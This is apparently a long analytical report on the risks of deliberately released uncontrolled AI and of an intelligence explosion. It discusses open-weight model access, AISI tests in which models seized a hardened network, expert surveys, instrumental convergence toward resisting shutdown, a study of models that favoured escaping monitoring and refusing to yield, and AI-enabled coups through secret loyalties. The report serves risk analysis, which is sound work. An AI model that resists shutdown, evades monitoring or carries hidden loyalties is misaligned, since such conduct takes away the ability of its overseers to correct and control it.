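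These views still deserve separate treatment because people who hold them may have the money, technical skill and colleagues that an angry loner lacks. A few may work at companies with the strongest models. One employee who believed that an AI deserved its freedom could do more damage by leaking it than many resentful people without that access.

On the other hand, someone who hopes for a worthy successor has good reason to care what the successor is like. A crude agent that wiped out humanity and then stopped because nobody was left to run the power stations would not be a successor. People with these views seem more likely to contribute to a disaster by opposing restrictions than by releasing a harmful AI themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this attitude as "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible and let it spread freely. Accelerationists could make it easier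 for somebody else to release a harmful AI.

### What many small chances add up to

The argument from rare individuals has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that n people each have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that their attempts are independent, so that one person's result tells you nothing about another's. The chance that a particular person fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

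1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of actors | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If ten actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1%, but with a thousand actors it rises to about 63%. The risk also grows over time. Ten actors who each have a 0.1% chance every year would reach the same 63% after a century.

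The value of p depends on who is counted in n. If n includes only people who already want a catastrophe, p is the chance that such a person gets a model, the model works, and the defences fail. If n includes everyone with the necessary skills, p must also account for the small chance that such a person wants a catastrophe. Counting everyone with the skills but giving each the success rate of a determined attacker makes the estimate far too high.

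Biology offers a rough check. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens. As far as anyone knows, none of them has deliberately started a pandemic. If each had had a 1-in-10,000 (0.01%) chance of doing so, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them did. The true chance per person has therefore probably been below 0.01%, far below the 0.1% in the first column.

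This record is less reassuring about the future, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI assistants to multiply the number of capable people by orders of magnitude. The newcomers would not have spent years in a profession that selects for patience and supervises its members, and some would have learned the subject because they wanted a weapon. Even if only one in a million of them ever caused a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic from three million such people would be about 95%.

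The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the attempts are independent. All the actors would choose from the same few models and face much the same defences, so their attempts would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the available AI is good enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, each of 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of success, and if it isn't, they all fail. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent.

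The actors would also affect one another. Someone who nearly succeeded might inspire imitators or publish the method, which would raise everyone else's chances. A clumsy early attempt might lower those chances by alerting governments and software companies.

The value of p also differs from person to person and changes over time. A few able people would probably account for most of the danger, so the police could reduce it substantially by stopping them, even if they never found the rest. Better models raise p and better defences lower it, perhaps within months. The formula is a good reason to take small chances seriously when many people have them, but it can't produce a forecast because nobody has measured n or p.

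### Getting hold of a capable model

The most obvious choice for someone who wanted to release a dangerous AI is an open-weight model, since users can train its safeguards away. The danger depends largely on how far such models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

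The gap is wider in cyber skills, the ability to attack and defend computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

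Since then, a more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has become available for anyone to download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that it matched a leading closed model from June on three new test networks. The gap between open and closed models had broadly held as both advanced.

The cyber gap may be wider partly because some developers deliberately weaken their models' cyber skills before release. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured how well its model could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, and reduced this ability before publishing the weights. This is the best objection to the claim that anyone can get a dangerous model, because developers can publish a model's weights without including its most dangerous skills. However, the weakened model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's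 tests, users can try to restore the skills through training, and other companies may not remove them.

A second obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3, the model Moonshot built its successor on, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good laptop has. An attacker would probably have to rent servers, and the company that owned them could cut the attacker off if it noticed anything wrong. But money would not be much of a barrier. In its July comparison, AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another.

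Attackers can also get access to closed models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has found attackers using illegal resellers of access. The resellers' customers still have to get past the developer's filters, and the developer can close the account. Thieves who stole the model's weights would face neither problem, and they would have the latest model instead of an open one several months old.

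The lag between closed and open-weight models only delays access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match its cyber skills between March and June 2027. AISI warned in July that the earlier lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps. By December, an open model had caught up with a model released after those jumps, which makes the projection more plausible.

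### Whether the model could do it

The most relevant recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. In most earlier tests of this kind, the designers had planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no intentional way in and that security specialists had reviewed its design. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, gave them a goal, and left them to work out how to reach it.

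GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

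In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier and weakly defended network, and AISI recorded success in only 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since then as a rapid advance. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

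The test still left out much of what protects a real organisation. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main omissions:

- The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them.
- AISI had turned off some of the operating system's own protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
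- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike those of most companies.
- The goal was narrow.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. An intruder that needs 15 hours in an undefended system may get nowhere in a defended one, although it would also behave more cautiously if it expected defenders. Some of the other limitations held the models back, and they might have done even better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person to guide them.

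*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Breaking into one company also falls far short of causing a catastrophe. A destructive agent might have to enter many different networks, stay there while people tried to remove it, and use its access to cause serious physical harm. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the agent gets only one attempt at each. If it succeeds 90% of the time at every step, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. At 99%, it works about 82% of the time. In practice, an agent could retry some steps, but failing at others would alert the defenders. This is the best reason to doubt that an agent would be competent enough to cause a catastrophe, but it gets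 weaker as models become more reliable.

Destroying humanity is also a difficult goal for an AI because it could not check whether it had succeeded until very late. AI systems are generally strongest at tasks where they can tell whether they have reached the goal, as the model could in AISI's test. An agent trying to destroy humanity would have to judge for months whether its plan was working, and AI systems are still weak at this kind of judgement. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a smaller goal with a clear test of success, such as disabling a particular power grid. That makes a limited catastrophe considerably more plausible than an attempt to kill everyone.

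### Whether defences would hold

Many people who think about AI and security expect defenders to win because governments and large companies have more money, computers and staff than any cult or lone attacker. Defenders can also use the best closed models months before attackers can download anything similar, an interval AISI calls preparation time. In principle, defenders could use a new model to find the flaws it can exploit and repair them before an open-weight model reaches the same level.

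Some of this was happening by late 2026. Serious software flaws came to light so quickly in October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) guessed that more and more people were working behind the scenes to repair the internet, and saw the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. He still expected the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. On 3 November, the NCSC said people were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using those flaws.

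Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, partly because capable open models had become so cheap. Both statements can be true if many of the attackers would have attacked anyway and had found a faster tool. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Ordinary precautions should therefore have stopped many of these attacks, but many organisations don't take them.

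*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) explains why Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks that AI favours attackers for now. An AI agent gets clear feedback on whether an attack has worked, but it is often hard to tell whether a defence has succeeded. Defenders also work on systems that people are using, so a bad repair can shut down the company they are trying to protect, whereas a failed attack does the attacker little harm. A person therefore has to approve each step of the defence, and defenders lose much of the speed that AI would give them.

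Publishing a software fix can help attackers if it reaches users late, because anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each. Defenders with a better model than the attacker's can still fail to protect users if they take two weeks to deliver its fixes.

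Still, Chismon's argument is mainly about break-ins, and a catastrophic release would also have to survive the response. Once an agent had done obvious damage, the owners of the affected computers would want to remove it, and companies and governments could cooperate against it with stronger models of their own. They could also disconnect important systems or restore them from backups, and they would accept the risk of a botched repair much more readily than usual. However, an agent could spread to machines whose owners never noticed, and defenders, unlike attackers, usually need permission to enter a stranger's computer. Better-resourced defenders seem likely to contain most such attacks eventually, though perhaps not before a fast one had done great harm.

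This reasoning is weakest in biology. A technology company can send a fix to a billion devices in days, but nobody can protect a billion people from a new disease that quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the attacker has the advantage because a disease grows exponentially and can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defence. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of people in the United States and half of those in Europe in the 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. Even defenders with better AI than the attacker would still have to make and deliver a vaccine.

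A biological attack also faces physical obstacles that a software attack does not. An AI agent has no hands, so someone must obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid being caught. If the person who released the agent did all that, the AI would be an adviser, and the case would be closer to ordinary misuse. Without that person's help, the agent would have to hire or deceive others, any of whom might become suspicious. Aum's failures show that such work is hard even for trained people with a laboratory, though they had no AI to point out their mistakes.

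Defenders can avoid some of the delay by preparing protection that works against any pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing waste water for early signs of an outbreak, using a type of ultraviolet light, and improving protective equipment. Governments would have to pay for these measures before they knew whether they needed them, which they often find difficult. But the same measures would help against natural pandemics and human attackers, so the money would not be wasted even if nobody ever released a dangerous AI.

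## How seriously researchers take each scenario

Many AI researchers take the singularity scenario seriously but disagree about how likely it is. They have said far less about the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and public statements, and varies widely in quality.

### The 2023 survey

The most widely quoted figure dates from October 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

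The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The typical respondent thought a disaster unlikely, while a minority thought it quite likely.

Other participants answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

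Grace and colleagues also described an argument for an intelligence explosion in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half of those asked gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. The claim is stronger than one about AI research alone because it covers all technology, but the word "could" makes it easier to accept.

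Participants then rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. Of those who answered, 86% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The second scenario comes closest in the survey to deliberately uncontrolled AI, but it describes misuse, since a group that uses AI to design a virus can keep control of the AI.

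In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of the survey's questions took the viewpoint of people who already worry about extinction. Some told participants to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the questions that made the assumption, but the question with the 5% median asked only about "future AI advances".

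### Later surveys

A University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, concludes that the researchers are not very concerned about an existential threat from AI.

The two results are compatible because an open question shows which danger comes to mind first, not how likely people think each one is. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction might still answer "misinformation" because they see it every day.

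AI Impacts' *FAQ* also reports that only 4% of the people the London team contacted responded, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, and that the team seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since it ran the earlier survey, but a 4% response rate is very low.

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published the views of 272 experts on 24 categories of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% in five categories, even if people took practical precautions over the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks of that size intolerable.

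These figures are higher than the 2023 median partly because the outcomes are less extreme. A catastrophe in this study could be financial or political, such as an authoritarian takeover, and most people would survive it.

Experts outside the leading companies have also tended to expect slower progress than people inside them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began in April 2026. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2028. Both dates now look late because leading models could finish week-long tasks by November, though the comparison is inexact because METR's usual measure requires success only about half the time.

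In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Three years earlier, Grace and colleagues had found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may well have shifted, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the two surveys are comparable only if they asked similar people similar questions.

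Slowing AI development and stopping it are very different policies, and a researcher might want either because of concerns about cyberattacks or lost jobs. A majority that favours slowing or stopping may therefore not expect an intelligence explosion.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers believe what they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

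Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Another passage in the paper says that all but one acknowledged the possibility. Still, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews and cited limited computing power as a constraint in 11. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

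Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that insiders had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies.

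The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and some of the evidence participants were waiting for has since arrived. One company researcher wondered when AI would manage 40-hour tasks and guessed it might take another five doublings of METR's time horizon. Leading models reached about 40 hours in November 2026. Some of the doubters may have changed their minds, but those who thought the real obstacle was choosing good ideas have less reason to change theirs.

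Field and colleagues rightly make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. They invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers or workshops on self-improving AI, and 25 took part. Participants also recommended other participants. Field developed the categories alone, and the team had the AI model Claude sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but weak evidence of how common each view is.

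Participants were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

### The statements of September 2026

A year after the interviews, researchers at the leading companies began to speak more bluntly and under their own names. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence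 first because it thought itself the only responsible company.

Coxon was mainly describing what his colleagues believed. Several researchers then gave their own estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his in a public post, which SmarterArticles describes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, gave his in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

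| Researcher | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% that AI kills everyone | Within ten years |
| Nanda | At least 10% that AI leads to human extinction | None in the quoted remark |
| Irving | About 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None in the quoted remark |

These figures are hard to compare without time periods. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over ten years would grow to 50% after about 66 years, so Hubinger and Irving could agree. But if Irving expects the outcome to be settled within a decade, he is far more pessimistic than Hubinger.

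Other researchers described the risk without giving numbers. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in another of the Palisade videos that it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

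Senior figures at the AI companies share the concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder helped write the Cambridge paper. Pachocki had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, as had Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder. That statement describes "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

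These people can see unreleased models and internal research, so their concern deserves more weight than an outsider's. It is unclear how many of their colleagues agree. Palisade sought testimony from worried researchers, and people who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to resign or record a video. Chief scientists who sign a statement about "a real risk" have not said whether they mean 1% or 50%.

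The Jerusalem Post also reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence, because companies list even remote dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement that opens with the words "Experts agree". Many experts agree that the race is dangerous, but the surveys and interviews show no such agreement about how quickly AI could improve itself or whether the process would sustain itself.

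### Researchers who reject the scenario

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, gives one of the most detailed recent arguments against the scenario. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he accepts that AI will outperform people at more and more intellectual tasks but denies that this makes a self-sustaining explosion likely.

Klainerman starts with systems that already improve themselves in some way. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but it used a method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software for programming tasks and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some that help train the model it runs on. Klainerman argues that improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from building a process of improvement that keeps going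 by itself.

He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has assembled a living cell from simple chemicals. Getting the parts of an AI research process to sustain each other might be just as hard.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because chemists are trying to start a process from nothing, whereas AI research is already running, with people doing the work that AI cannot yet do. Companies can replace those people one task at a time and see whether the process still works. They may get stuck at the last few tasks, but they don't have to assemble everything at once.

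Klainerman's other main argument is about new ideas. AI systems learn by optimising towards a goal that people have set, such as predicting the next word. He asks what goal of that kind could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that produced them. One of the PhD students whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly said that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field.

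If further progress in AI requires discoveries of that kind, an explosion could stall even after AI had taken over all the routine work. But many small gains in efficiency, which companies can measure fairly quickly, could be enough to speed up AI research a great deal without them. Klainerman's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will soon surpass people in every respect than against a shorter explosion within AI research.

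His scepticism also rests partly on his philosophy. He doubts that algorithms can reproduce judgement, taste and imagination, and he believes the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. Readers who think the brain is a biological machine, as Bengio does, have less reason to accept this part of his argument.

One researcher at a leading company expressed a milder doubt, telling Field and colleagues that people wrongly imagine self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working. This researcher thought it was already happening and would continue gradually. Someone who holds this view can still worry about where the process leads, but gradual progress would give people more time to notice problems.

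### The attention that deliberate release gets

Deliberate release falls between the categories researchers normally use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Deliberately releasing a harmful AI involves both malicious use and loss of control, and the report covers that possibility in only one paragraph.

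The leading companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they test for and respond to dangerous abilities, have a similar gap. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach the highest level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. The framework therefore gives the singularity scenario its own category and a checkable threshold, but has no category for someone giving up control of a model on purpose.

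This is partly because such frameworks rate what a model can do, not what its user intends. A model that can design a virus is dangerous whether its user wants to blackmail someone or kill everyone. The same safeguards help against both, so there is more protection against deliberate release than its rare mention suggests. But the frameworks apply to a company's own models and do little about an open-weight model from another developer.

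Surveys also tend to cover misuse. MIT Sloan says the risks in the study of 272 experts included people using AI to hack systems, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Most cybercriminals want money, so this forecast is of little help in estimating how many people would release an AI to cause destruction.

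Of the warnings made in September 2026, the one from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, came closest to describing deliberate release. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes his essay about "self-sovereign" agents, the kind the Automaton's maker set out to build. Ball thought a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

Kallenborn and Ackerman's 2023 judgement about terrorists is still the closest thing to an expert assessment of the worst case, but it predates AI agents that can break into well-protected networks by themselves. The lack of newer estimates is a reason for uncertainty rather than reassurance, because researchers may have neglected the scenario for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. Most of them study how AI systems behave, and few study people who want to cause mass death.

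### How much weight the numbers can carry

Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI describes a group of people who had forecast AI progress in 2025, many of whom resembled junior members of the AI safety community. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a public talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares had co-written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

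| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% |
| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, from human-level AI | Three-quarters said over 10% |
| 89 people before the Harvard talk | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% |
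| The same 89 people after the talk | The same | Median between 60% and 80% |

Most of the difference probably comes from who chose to take part, since people who attend a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already. People answering the Harvard question also had to assume that nobody would do much to restrain the companies, which could have raised their estimates.

The event lasted about an hour and included both Soares's case and objections. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers' estimates moved so much in an hour that they are closer to impressions than to measurements.

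Low response rates also make survey results less reliable. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but only 15% of those contacted responded, the true share among everyone contacted could in theory be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on what the others think. The real error is probably much smaller, because people who ignore surveys are often just busy. But a larger sample would not remove the error if the same kinds of people kept declining.

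Even with perfect samples, the estimates would not rest on a shared method. An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will fail from the strength of its parts and the record of similar bridges, but no such record exists for superintelligent AI systems. Researchers who give the same percentage may also have different disasters in mind, as Conitzer thought the members of his working group did. Averaging their estimates shows what the group believes but does not make up for the missing evidence.

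The numbers are still useful for some decisions. Many well-informed people think the chance of a disaster from AI is at least several per cent, which is ample reason for governments to inspect the companies and pay for safety research. Whether the true figure is 2% or 20% matters little for that purpose, but it would matter more in deciding whether a pause lasting many years is worth its drawbacks. The numbers are of almost no use in deciding how to divide effort between the two scenarios, because none of these surveys asked for the probability of a deliberate release.

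## How the two scenarios differ from the main arguments for catastrophic risk

Someone can reject both scenarios and still think AI might cause a catastrophe. Capable AI could turn against people without anyone wanting it to. People could use AI to make weapons or attack computers. Humanity could slowly lose its influence as AI takes over its work, or a small group could use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power as separate challenges, and solving one would not solve the others.

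### Misalignment without malice

In the classic text, the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal, even one as pointless as counting grains of sand. He also argues that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. An AI with the sand-counting goal would count less sand if it were switched off or given a different goal, and it could count faster with more money, computing power and skill. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, protect its goal and gather resources, and so does an AI with almost any other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

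In this argument, the AI harms people because they are in its way or own something it can use. This may happen even if its developers are kind and their instructions are harmless. But the AI must pursue its goal persistently, plan well, and find that taking power works better than cooperating. An AI that only has to book one flight would gain little from seizing resources, so the argument is most convincing for large or open-ended goals. The AI must also be capable of overpowering people, though human researchers could build such an AI gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

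Training AI to accept human control is the obvious remedy, but it can make misuse easier. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on answers that an AI had revised to fit a written set of principles. One set described a virtuous agent with self-respect and its own projects. Another described a subordinate that takes its aims from people. With more training, the virtuous models increasingly favoured gaining resources, escaping constant monitoring and refusing to yield. The subordinate models showed these tendencies least but were the most willing to help with weapons, crime and other harmful requests.

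This result came partly from the study's design, since the virtuous principles called for autonomy. The models were also far less capable than the leading ones, and the tests measured tendencies that would be dangerous only in a much stronger system. Still, the conflict is easy to understand, because an AI that always obeys will also obey a murderer.

### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a standard statement of the misuse argument, in which AI gives a malicious person skills they lack. Such misuse requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with bad aims of its own.

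The evidence is strongest for computer attacks, because they are already happening. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio cites attacks in late 2025 that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allegedly on behalf of the Chinese state. He thinks AI's usefulness to hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block it. But hackers who work for a state usually want secrets, so although such attacks show that the tools work, they aren't evidence that the users want a catastrophe. In biology, nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with AI's help, and the argument rests mainly on tests of what models know.

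### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that involves no malicious actor or AI rebellion and perhaps has no identifiable date. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions will need people less and have less reason to listen to them.

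Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its neighbours. These losses of human influence also reinforce one another. Companies with AI workforces would have more money for lobbying, and a state that collected most of its taxes from them would depend less on its voters. People might become unable to change course even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because rulers who can fund an army without taxing their citizens have often given those citizens little say in government.

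Voters could act first, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians listen to them. But pensioners vote in a system that other people still staff and defend, and gradual change might never produce the crisis that makes voters act. So far the case for this gradual scenario consists mainly of reasoning and historical comparison. The scenario is in some ways the opposite of the singularity, since its slow pace makes the danger easy to miss.

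### AI-assisted seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways people could use AI to take over. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else has.

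An AI-enabled coup requires a ruthless person, but not one who wants to kill everyone, which makes the motive much easier to believe. Plotters have attempted hundreds of coups since the Second World War, whereas people who want to end humanity are very rare. Plotters would also want to keep tight control of their AI rather than deliberately release it. Davidson and colleagues want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

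### The arguments compared

In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli examines whether an intelligence explosion would sustain itself. In his model, an explosion requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less computing power, and neither improvement can substitute for the other. On recent data, AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, but its efficiency gains are borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. This figure reflects limited knowledge more than a prediction, since uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for almost half of the uncertainty in the result.

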